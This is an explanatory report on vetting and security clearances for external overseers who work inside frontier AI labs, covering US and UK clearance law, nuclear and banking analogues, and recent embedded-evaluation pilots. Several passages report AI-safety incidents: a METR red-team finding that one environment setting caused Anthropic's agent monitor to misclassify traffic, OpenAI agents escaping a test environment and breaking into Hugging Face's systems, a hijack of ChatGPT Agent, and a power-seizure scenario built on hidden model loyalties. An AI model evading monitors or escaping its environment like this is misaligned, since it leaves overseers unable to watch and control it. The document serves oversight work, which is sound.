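# Security clearances and personnel vetting for external overseers of AI labs

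## Who the outside overseers are and what they see

A few private companies, known as labs, train the most capable AI models. The best-known American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. For years, most of what the public knew about the safety of a lab's models came from the lab itself. Outsiders could test a finished product over the internet, but they seldom saw how the lab had trained it or what it did inside the company. Since spring 2026, a few outsiders have begun working with the labs' internal systems, some of them in the labs' offices and on company laptops, so someone has to decide who gets in.

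These people are external overseers, meaning anyone outside the lab who checks its conduct or its systems. Vetting is any check on an overseer's identity, history, interests and reliability, whoever carries it out. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. Classified information is information that a government has marked as secret under its own law, so a lab's trade secrets can be unclassified even if they are worth billions of dollars.

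*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual case for outside overseers. It argues that many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so labs cannot solve the problem by publishing everything. It also argues that the public should not rely on companies "checking their own homework", given how poorly that has worked in other industries. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's private books and publishing a conclusion.

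### The kinds of overseer

Nonprofits have done most of the outside evaluation so far. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent. Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio tests what they can do in biology. Commercial firms have now joined them. In September 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

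In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, put the size of the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Evaluators also tend to know the people they examine. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that hosts some lab staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British systems-assurance specialist, told NPR that such ties are close to unavoidable, since people with the right expertise will have met.

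State law is creating another kind of overseer, an auditor whom labs are required to hire. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits too. NPR reported that no law yet mandates third-party evaluation. That report and the Illinois requirement can both be right if "evaluation" means testing a lab's models, not auditing its compliance with a statute.

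Governments also test models, mainly through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both formerly called "AI Safety Institutes". OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with both, and that it had given its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. International inspectors for AI have been proposed but do not yet exist. The proposals are usually based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with the states concerned.

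### From testing at a distance to working inside

Outside evaluators were testing unreleased models before any of the recent arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's practice to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Typically, the lab gives the evaluator access to an early version of a model through a programming interface, the evaluator runs its tests, and the lab publishes some of the results in the report that accompanies the release. Evaluators rarely have enough time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to examine the Astra model but gave it four, according to NPR, while under the evaluators' own voluntary standard a proper evaluation often needs 20 or more.

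In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking to find weaknesses) part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count this as the first embedded assessment of a lab and describe one of the flaws it uncovered. Changing a single setting in an agent's computing environment caused the system to misclassify the agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The exercise was small, but it is decent evidence for the central claim about embedding, which is that some faults can't be seen from outside.

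The second exercise followed an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment of an internal test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate on site. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not query the model involved. There was so much material that they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they rated the agents' judgment well below a human researcher's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests on a finished model could never have caught this incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

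In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. The term has since come to mean external overseers who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems, staff or documents. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators as well. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking the labs to use evaluators that no lab owns or governs, and never to make payment depend on the findings. In late September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

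Anthropic has done the most to keep its promise. Under an arrangement that it announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Three weeks later METR published the first product of the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studies how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but they disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

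OpenAI started later and has given outsiders less access. On 16 November, it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December, and warned in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered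 that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Both sides may be right, but the November terms clearly fall short of the September pledge.

At a meeting in early December, the signatories of the accord promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state agency, and its article quotes a White House statement.

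### What an overseer may meet

How much vetting an overseer needs depends on what they will see. The table is ordered roughly from the least sensitive material to the most.

| What the overseer meets | What it consists of | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | The product that any customer can use | Very little, unless the overseer has found a way around the safeguards that the lab has yet to fix |
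| Unreleased models | Versions from partway through training, or versions without the usual refusals | Give a stranger a model that will help with hacking or biological weapons; tell rivals what is coming |
| Internal logs and staff | Records of what AI agents did inside the company, incident reports, talks with engineers | Show which misbehaviour the lab's monitors miss; expose employees who spoke frankly |
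| Training methods | Source code, training data, model architecture, use of computing power | Let a rival company or a foreign state catch up without paying for the research |
| Model weights | The numbers that a model acquires in training, which together are the model | Let a thief run the model anywhere and strip out its safeguards, with no way for the lab to recall it |
| Security arrangements | How the lab guards its weights, who holds which permissions, where the gaps are | Show a thief, or a hostile insider, the way to everything above |
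| Government-classified test material | Questions and answers on matters such as nuclear weapons, for checking what a model knows | Help somebody build the weapon; reveal what a government knows |

The order is debatable in places. A full account of a lab's security might do less harm than the weights, or more if it let a thief take the weights and every later version. Theft is also not the only risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that an attacker who got hold of an evaluator's access might remove safety controls or insert a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in.

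The present arrangements cover about the top half of the table. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation, items including model checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Anthropic withholds its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It has also separated the six embedded evaluators from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six see.

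Measures of that kind work well for files but less well for what an evaluator learns by being in the building. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as a document on research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach a security problem. An evaluator may also overhear a conversation unrelated to the assessment. A lab can screen a laptop at the door, but it has to rely on evaluators' character and contracts to protect what they remember, which is the main reason to vet the person as well as control the device.

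### Two dangers that pull against each other

The first danger is that an outsider may steal secrets for a rival or a foreign state, leak them through carelessness, or take a job with a competitor a month later. Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting and cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator may not work for a competing lab. They add that under strict enough rules an embedded evaluator could pose less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. The risk from six evaluators is therefore best judged against the risk from the lab's own workforce, which is far larger and already holds the same secrets. A handful of pilots less than a year old cannot show how often evaluators would leak.

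The second danger is that keeping outsiders out leaves a few insiders to judge their own work. In the mild case, they miss flaws, as Anthropic's staff missed the ones METR found in three weeks.

In the severe version, a few people at the top of a lab, perhaps with allies in government, use AI to seize power. Seizing a government has always required many soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, but sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of their work and might obey whoever controlled their training. The people at the top could give a model a hidden loyalty to themselves or keep the strongest model for their private use, and hardly anyone else would know. An evaluator who reads training data and logs is one of the few people who could notice. Nobody has documented such an attempt, and the argument probably depends on systems more capable than today's, so people who expect those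 systems soon will give it more weight.

Vetting addresses the first danger but can worsen the second. Every check excludes some candidates from a field that already has few, and whoever runs the checks can use them to keep out people they find inconvenient. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. OpenAI also approves individual members of some of the assessment teams. Giving the task to a government doesn't solve this problem, because officials have favourites and enemies too, and in the severe version some of them are part of the plan.

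Vetting is also only one of three separate controls, along with need-to-know and security clearance. The Transluce pilot illustrates the first two. OpenAI vets each Transluce researcher before the work starts and may screen for problems of security, confidentiality and conflict of interest. The researchers who pass get a handful of models, selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. This limit is an example of need-to-know, the rule that even a trusted person sees only what the task requires. The published terms don't mention a security clearance, and nothing in the material they list would require one. But if one of the same researchers had to mark a model's answers against a classified set of questions about nuclear weapons, OpenAI's approval would not be enough. A government would have to clear her first, and even then she would see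 only the questions she had to mark.

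## Deciding whether a government clearance is needed

The researcher with the classified nuclear questions needs a clearance because the government owns the questions. She could read all of a lab's training code without one because the code belongs to the lab. In most cases, whether an overseer needs a clearance depends on whether the government owns the information. This is easy to miss because a lab's most valuable secrets seem like something a clearance should protect.

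### What US officials may classify

According to RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, a candidate can get a US clearance only if they need classified information for official duties, a government agency sponsors them, and that agency finds them eligible after a background investigation.

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the rules for who can get a clearance. It covers agency staff, contractors and others who act for an agency, so it doesn't cover a METR evaluator who works at Anthropic under a private agreement. The order also forbids an agency to grant eligibility merely so that someone can enter a controlled area, if the agency can reasonably keep classified material away from that person. An agency that issued clearances just to let people into AI labs would be breaking this rule.

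President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 sets the rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it, where "control" means the originating agency's power to decide who sees it. The information must also concern a listed subject, and an official must be able to describe the damage that a leak would do to national security. Model weights might well meet the subject and damage requirements, since the listed subjects include scientific and technological matters that bear on national security. But weights that a lab trains for its own business do not meet the ownership requirement, because they are the lab's trade secret, however dangerous the model is.

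### When private work becomes a government secret

Government contracts are the most likely exception. If an agency pays a lab to adapt a model for intelligence work, or the lab trains a version on classified documents, officials can classify the result. An overseer would need a clearance to examine that version but not the commercial model it came from. A lab could therefore keep uncleared overseers from examining part of its work by doing it under a classified contract. An access agreement should at least require the lab to disclose that such work exists, where the law allows.

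The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of the material for them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted whoever produces it, even if no official has classified it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had never held a clearance. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. A model might produce a real weapon detail in reply to an evaluator's test question. It is unclear whether a court would treat that output as Restricted Data, so private evaluators would be wise to agree with the Department of Energy beforehand on what to do if it happens.

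The third route, the invention secrecy order, matters less. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention when a defence agency believes that publication would harm national security, even if the government paid for none of the work. But the process starts with a patent application, and labs mostly keep their weights and training methods secret instead of patenting them. An order would also restrict disclosure of only the invention in the application.

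### Where overseers do meet classified material

Government testing is the main area where a clearance may be needed. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that CAISI, the US testing centre, had completed more than 40 assessments under voluntary agreements with the main American labs. Some covered unreleased models, and labs sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could look for national security risks.

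Much of this work requires no classified information. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI has tested the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. In a separate exercise, its staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. They found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI described all of this on its public website.

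The classified part is growing, though. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models. The agency's director is to use the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and officials will share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An outside evaluator checking whether the government had measured a model correctly would presumably need a clearance or an unclassified summary.

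Agencies can produce such summaries. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, had given it a list of warning signs for dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency prepared the list at a classification level it could share with the company's teams, who used it to build a filter. Where an agency is willing to do this, fewer overseers need clearances.

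In Britain, AISI has asked in its job advertisements for a criminal-record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a basic check on identity, work history and the right to work. It has preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, with higher clearance for some posts. So even a government institute that tests unreleased models doesn't require the highest level of vetting for every post.

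### The case for clearances

Supporters of clearances point to the threat of theft by rival intelligence services. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that these services already target the labs, which still run themselves like ordinary technology companies. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI describing attacks that cost less than $20,000 and could paralyse a data centre. He would require very little for low-risk models, but for the highest-risk ones he wants personnel to have federal vetting, a clearance and continuous security training.

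Arnold has written extensively on the harms of government secrecy, so he isn't inclined to favor it. He also concedes the legal point by asking for a new classification system that would treat models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Without that system, there would be no classified information for his clearances to cover.

Other security specialists are less sure that the state has to do the vetting. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to specify what it would take to stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. They sort posts into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level, and think this is the closest private companies can feasibly get to a government clearance programme. They leave open whether that is close enough. If it isn't, their options include classified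 contracts, new legal authority and government information-sharing with labs.

The best argument for state involvement is that a government might know that a foreign intelligence service has been cultivating a candidate. A private screener can call referees and search court records, but is unlikely to learn this. Sharing such information doesn't strictly require a clearance, since an agency could in principle check a name against its files and warn the lab. The Trump administration has taken a step toward something similar. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. The partnerships are with labs, and it is unclear whether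 a lab could ask for help vetting an outside evaluator.

Criminal penalties, which supporters also cite, are a weaker argument for clearances than they seem. The penalties for leaking classified information depend on what the person leaks, so a cleared evaluator who sold a lab's unclassified training code would not face them. He could still go to prison for stealing trade secrets under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, for up to 15 years if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government, but that law applies whether or not the thief holds a clearance.

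Some also hope that a clearance would give evaluators a credential that everyone recognises. Federal agencies must generally accept one another's clearances, which helps a person who works for several of them, but labs have no such duty. ClearanceJobs expects that cleared scientists would become "the gatekeepers of national security-grade AI", though it is a recruitment site for cleared workers and would benefit if they did.

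### The case against

Opponents also worry that clearances take too long. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most American expertise in AI security is outside government, in companies, universities and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and that existing hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring those people in fast enough in a crisis. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI, and a clearance process that takes months would have finished long after they left.

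Clearances also shrink the pool of possible overseers, since they shut out most foreign nationals and give officials a way to exclude critics. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, warns of a wider shift in which decisions about who may use the most capable models move from open politics into national security.

A clearance can also restrict what an overseer publishes. An embedded evaluator is useful largely because she can tell the public her conclusions. Someone who receives classified information signs a nondisclosure agreement that outlasts the job, and anything she writes that draws on that information may need official approval. The June order has already raised this problem. The think tank IAPS noted that the order does not settle which factors will define a covered model, or how many of them will be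 public. Officials finished the accompanying framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August, but, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish it.

These drawbacks come mainly from classification and the clearance system, and a lab can avoid most of them by vetting people some other way. This is a strong argument against using clearances for unclassified work, though not against vetting itself.

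### What RAND and RUSI recommend

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced the five security levels that Thiergart and colleagues build on. Its immediate advice, as RAND summarised it in a newsletter, includes cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights, running insider-threat programmes and hiring outsiders to simulate an attack. For an overseer, the first and last of these conflict, because the lab would be restricting access to the weights while inviting outsiders to try to steal them. In practice, the lab can resolve this by letting outsiders test the defences, or query the model, without giving them a copy of the weights.

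RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, deals with research ideas. It identifies 44 ways to attack them, and its main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only a part. Its personnel checks become more intensive as the expected attacker becomes more capable. RAND leaves each organisation to decide how much protection each insight needs.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, is the most detailed work on evaluators themselves. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on the views of 39 experts, some of them from labs. Google funded it, and it excludes testing by government regulators.

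Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of each combination of access type and harm type as low, medium or high. Sending questions to a model and reading its replies is among the least risky kinds of access. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and permission to change them is the riskiest kind of access. The paper calls the ratings indicative, and they are based more on expert judgement than on recorded cases of evaluators doing harm.

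Few of the paper's remedies concern people. They include "security screening of personnel" against model theft and "third-party vetting" against the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the paper suggests that developers might tier access by clearance or by the scope of the evaluation. Most of the others concern passwords, logs, secure computing environments and contract terms. The paper assigns every remedy to the lab alone or to the lab and evaluator together, and none to a government, partly because of its scope. It lists no remedy for manipulation of the model, though that is one of the main dangers of the access it rates riskiest. Character matters most in evaluators who can alter a model, so a lab using the framework should add its own check on them.

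Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, propose a larger role for the state without requiring clearances. They would protect models through secure computing, on-site rules and contracts. National bodies, such as AI safety institutes, would accredit the evaluators, so a government would vouch for their competence and procedures without classifying any information.

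### How nuclear plants and banks vet people

Vetting can be strict without a security clearance, as it is at American nuclear power plants. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 73.56, requires the company running a plant to decide whether workers are trustworthy and reliable before they can enter its protected areas unescorted. With a worker's consent, the company confirms their identity and work history, checks their credit record, asks others about their character, and sends their fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal-record check. The worker also takes a psychological assessment. After access is granted, supervisors and colleagues watch for worrying changes in behaviour, the worker must report any arrest, and the company repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. Anyone denied access can see the grounds, respond to them, and have an impartial reviewer examine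 the decision.

The rule covers people who could damage safety or security through a computer without entering the plant, an approach that would suit remote evaluators. Operators can also rely on each other's checks, so contractors need not start the vetting over each time they move between plants. AI evaluators also move between competing companies, but they have no such arrangement.

Government inspectors at the same plants do hold clearances, because the Commission requires them of its own staff. A separate rule gives its resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they identify themselves and comply with the site's security and safety controls. Altman promised evaluators similar access in September, but the law guarantees it to the nuclear inspectors.

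Congress has also protected some unclassified nuclear information. Details of a plant's defenses count as "Safeguards Information", which people may see only if they need to know it and have passed a trustworthiness check. Leakers can face criminal prosecution. A similar law for model weights would achieve much of what Arnold wants without classifying private research. However, a statute lets plant operators use FBI records, and labs would need Congress to give them equivalent authority.

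Bank supervision relies more on examiners' legal duties than on screening. Federal examiners read private loan files, and at the largest banks some of them work on site all year. They normally hold "public trust" positions, which RAND distinguishes from posts that need a clearance. The agency checks each candidate's background and decides whether they are suitable. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime. Examiners face limits on borrowing from banks they examine, and senior ones must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. These measures guard against favouritism and indiscretion far better than they would against a foreign spy, and the criminal ban on disclosure wouldn't cover a nonprofit's evaluators.

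Britain separates vetting from access to classified information more openly than the United States does. Its counter-terrorist check can apply to people who need unescorted access to certain commercial or industrial sites at particular risk of attack, whether or not they will see classified documents. The British government could probably extend that model to a lab more easily than the US government could extend its clearances.

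### What the accord and later rules require

The White House Accord of September 2026 requires no vetting. Its clauses, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), include no procedure for screening the promised outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories did not create a government-appointed auditor either. OpenAI presented its November programme, in which the company does the vetting, as part of its commitments under the accord.

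Some professional auditors say that nobody has set entry requirements for AI auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who will audit the AI auditors and called the problem a "giant loophole" (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers would gain from higher entry requirements, but they are probably right that none exist.

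Under Executive Order 14409, the voluntary framework must include "appropriate" insider-risk and confidentiality requirements for when a lab gives the government early access to a covered model. A lab could reasonably cite these requirements to ask how an agency screens its own testers. The order rules out mandatory licensing and does not require clearances for private evaluators.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks labs that sign its security chapter to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased model weights. It doesn't ask for a government clearance.

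American rules may still change. The accord's signatories have promised minimum standards. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is also due to report 120 days after its creation on 4 October, around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Choosing the check

No regulator has published a schedule that matches checks to assets. The schedule below separates government secrets from private ones, as the law does, and bases the checks for private secrets on nuclear and banking practice. Each row also includes the checks in the rows above it, until government material begins.

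| What the overseer will handle | US clearance? | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | No | Identity, plus an agreement on reporting dangerous flaws |
| Unreleased models, through a controlled interface | No | Work history, conflicts of interest, a confidentiality contract |
| Internal logs and interviews with staff | No | References and rules on protecting employees who speak frankly |
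| Source code, training data and architecture | No | Criminal-record check where the law allows, need-to-know limits, a cooling-off period |
| Weights, or permission to alter a model | No | Checks as at a nuclear plant, repeated over time; supervised sessions; no copies; a government warning service if one exists |
| The lab's security arrangements | No, unless they include government secrets | The same, with each overseer seeing only part of the system |
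| A model adapted under a classified contract | Yes, if officials have classified it | Clearance at the level of the material, through a sponsor |
| Classified cyber or biological tests | Yes | Clearance, or an unclassified summary for everyone else |
| Nuclear weapon design information | Yes | Department of Energy clearance; uncleared evaluators agree in advance how to handle accidental finds |
| An invention under a secrecy order | Not automatically | Permission under the terms of the order |

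## Clearing a person

An evaluator who needs to see the government's classified cyber tests cannot apply for a clearance herself. According to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a guide from a firm that advises federal contractors, a federal agency can sponsor her, and so can an approved contractor that has a job requiring access. A nonprofit such as METR could sponsor its own staff only if it held a facility clearance. The candidate must also be a US citizen, with narrow exceptions.

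### From request to decision

The sponsor first decides which clearance level the job requires. The two relevant levels are Secret, for information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret, for information whose release could do "exceptionally grave" damage. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, listing her addresses and jobs for the past ten years, her relatives, her foreign contacts and travel, and any debts, arrests or drug use. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

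A simpler form is being introduced, but agencies collected only about 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run vetting reform. Errors on either form cause delays. In the same quarter, investigators sent back 2.9% of submissions, and each took an average of 12.5 days to correct.

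The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then investigates. It handles about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly search records. For Top Secret, they also interview the candidate and people who know her. A former CIA executive, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, recalls an investigation that took about six months and included a polygraph. The CIA requires a polygraph of its applicants, but most agencies do not.

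Finally, an official called an adjudicator decides whether the candidate is an acceptable risk. Adjudicators apply the Security Executive Agent's *SEAD 4*, a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence that sets one standard for all agencies. It contains 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- finances
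- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline lists facts that count against a candidate and facts that can outweigh them. No single fact is supposed to settle the matter. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes a "whole-person concept", under which adjudicators weigh all the reliable information they have, good and bad. But they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, so anything investigators cannot establish about a candidate with a complicated life counts against them.

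### Where AI researchers run into trouble

Foreign influence is probably the hardest guideline for this group, because many American citizens who work on AI were born abroad or have close family there. Adjudicators ask how close the ties are, which country they are in, and whether its government could use them to pressure the candidate. These ties can count against her even if she has done nothing wrong. The judges who hear contractors' cases say that someone with immediate family in a hostile country faces a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. A Chinese-born US citizen who phones her parents in Shanghai every week would therefore face a much heavier burden than an equally skilled colleague from Ohio. Foreign co-authors, grants and property raise similar but usually milder concerns.

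The guideline on drug use follows federal law, under which recreational cannabis is illegal even in states that permit it. Federal statute bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully. Past use is less serious. In 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that earlier recreational use of cannabis was relevant but should not decide a case by itself, and that candidates should stop using it once they begin the process. A researcher in San Francisco who uses cannabis or psychedelics can often qualify after stopping, but not in time for an assessment that starts next month.

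The guideline on outside activities can be a problem for evaluators. It covers paid or voluntary work for foreign governments and organisations, and for any organisation, American or foreign, that analyses or publishes material on intelligence, defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. Publishing such analysis is the main work of METR and Apollo Research. Adjudicators can accept an activity that doesn't conflict with the person's security duties, and many think-tank staff hold clearances. Still, an evaluator with advisory roles at institutes in London and Singapore would probably have to explain each role and might have to give some up.

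Finances are a common reason for refusing contractors clearances, but well-paid AI researchers are less likely than most to have the unpaid debts that adjudicators worry about. Unfiled taxes or unexplained wealth would count against them. A large holding of shares in a lab would matter very little to adjudicators, since the holder can easily show where it came from, yet it may be the most important financial fact about an overseer. Adjudicators ask whether a candidate might betray the United States, not whether she would be lenient with Anthropic because she owns part of it, or harsh because she owns part of OpenAI.

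Two more guidelines could count against people whom an oversight scheme would particularly want. Some security researchers broke into computers when they were young, which falls under the guideline on use of information technology. The guideline on protected information covers a company's proprietary information as well as government secrets, so a former lab employee who gave internal safety documents to a journalist would have to account for the disclosure, even if she did it in the public interest.

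### Early access, appeals and later checks

Agencies can make a preliminary determination that lets someone start work while the investigation continues, based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80% of workers start this way, though only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

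A preliminary determination lets a person start work but does not necessarily give her access to classified information. For that, a contractor's employee needs an interim clearance. An interim Top Secret clearance covers most Top Secret material, but it covers nuclear weapon information only up to Secret. Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for intelligence sources and methods, requires a separate nomination. This category is likely to include some of the National Security Agency's work on cyber capabilities. According to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), the federal committee that advises on security rules for contractors, industry members had complained about the nomination process for more than a year without seeing any improvement.

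Candidates can contest a final refusal, but not the refusal of an interim clearance. For contractors' staff, the procedure is in the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a directive that now incorporates the 2017 guidelines. The government sends a Statement of Reasons, and the candidate has 20 days to answer. She may ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the government's. The losing side can go to an appeal board. Ordinary courts offer little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that outside judges should not normally second-guess the merits of a clearance decision.

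Someone who already holds a clearance can still lose access quickly. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job site for cleared workers, points out that DCSA can suspend a contractor's access in the middle of a contract, whereas permanent revocation has to begin with a Statement of Reasons. An evaluator could therefore lose her access in a day and need longer than her whole assessment to get it back. Officials could also misuse suspension against a critic.

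Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. DCSA stopped taking orders for most of these reviews at the end of June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. ExecutiveGov reported that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, took an average of 13 days to review each, and rated 92% of them low-risk. Contractors complain that DCSA sets no deadline for resolving alerts and that an open alert can stop someone from moving to a new project. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

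Agencies are supposed to honour one another's clearance decisions. Moving a clearance within the Pentagon takes up to two days, but elsewhere the time depends on the agency. The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem* quotes Congressman Kweisi Mfume telling a hearing that, in a GAO survey of 31 agencies, more than half did not trust the others' vetting and felt they had to repeat some of it. GAO found in 2024 that the government lacked the data to tell how often agencies honour each other's clearances. An evaluator cleared by the Pentagon who then needs access to the Energy Department's nuclear material should allow time for a second round of vetting.

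### The British levels

Britain has a ladder of checks, and candidates can't apply for these themselves either.

| Level | What it is for | Main checks | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Ordinary government work, with occasional sight of SECRET | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | No fixed period, but candidates account for long stays abroad |
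| Counter-Terrorist Check | Sensitive sites and people at risk of attack | Questionnaire, criminal record, records of the Security Service (MI5) | 3 years |
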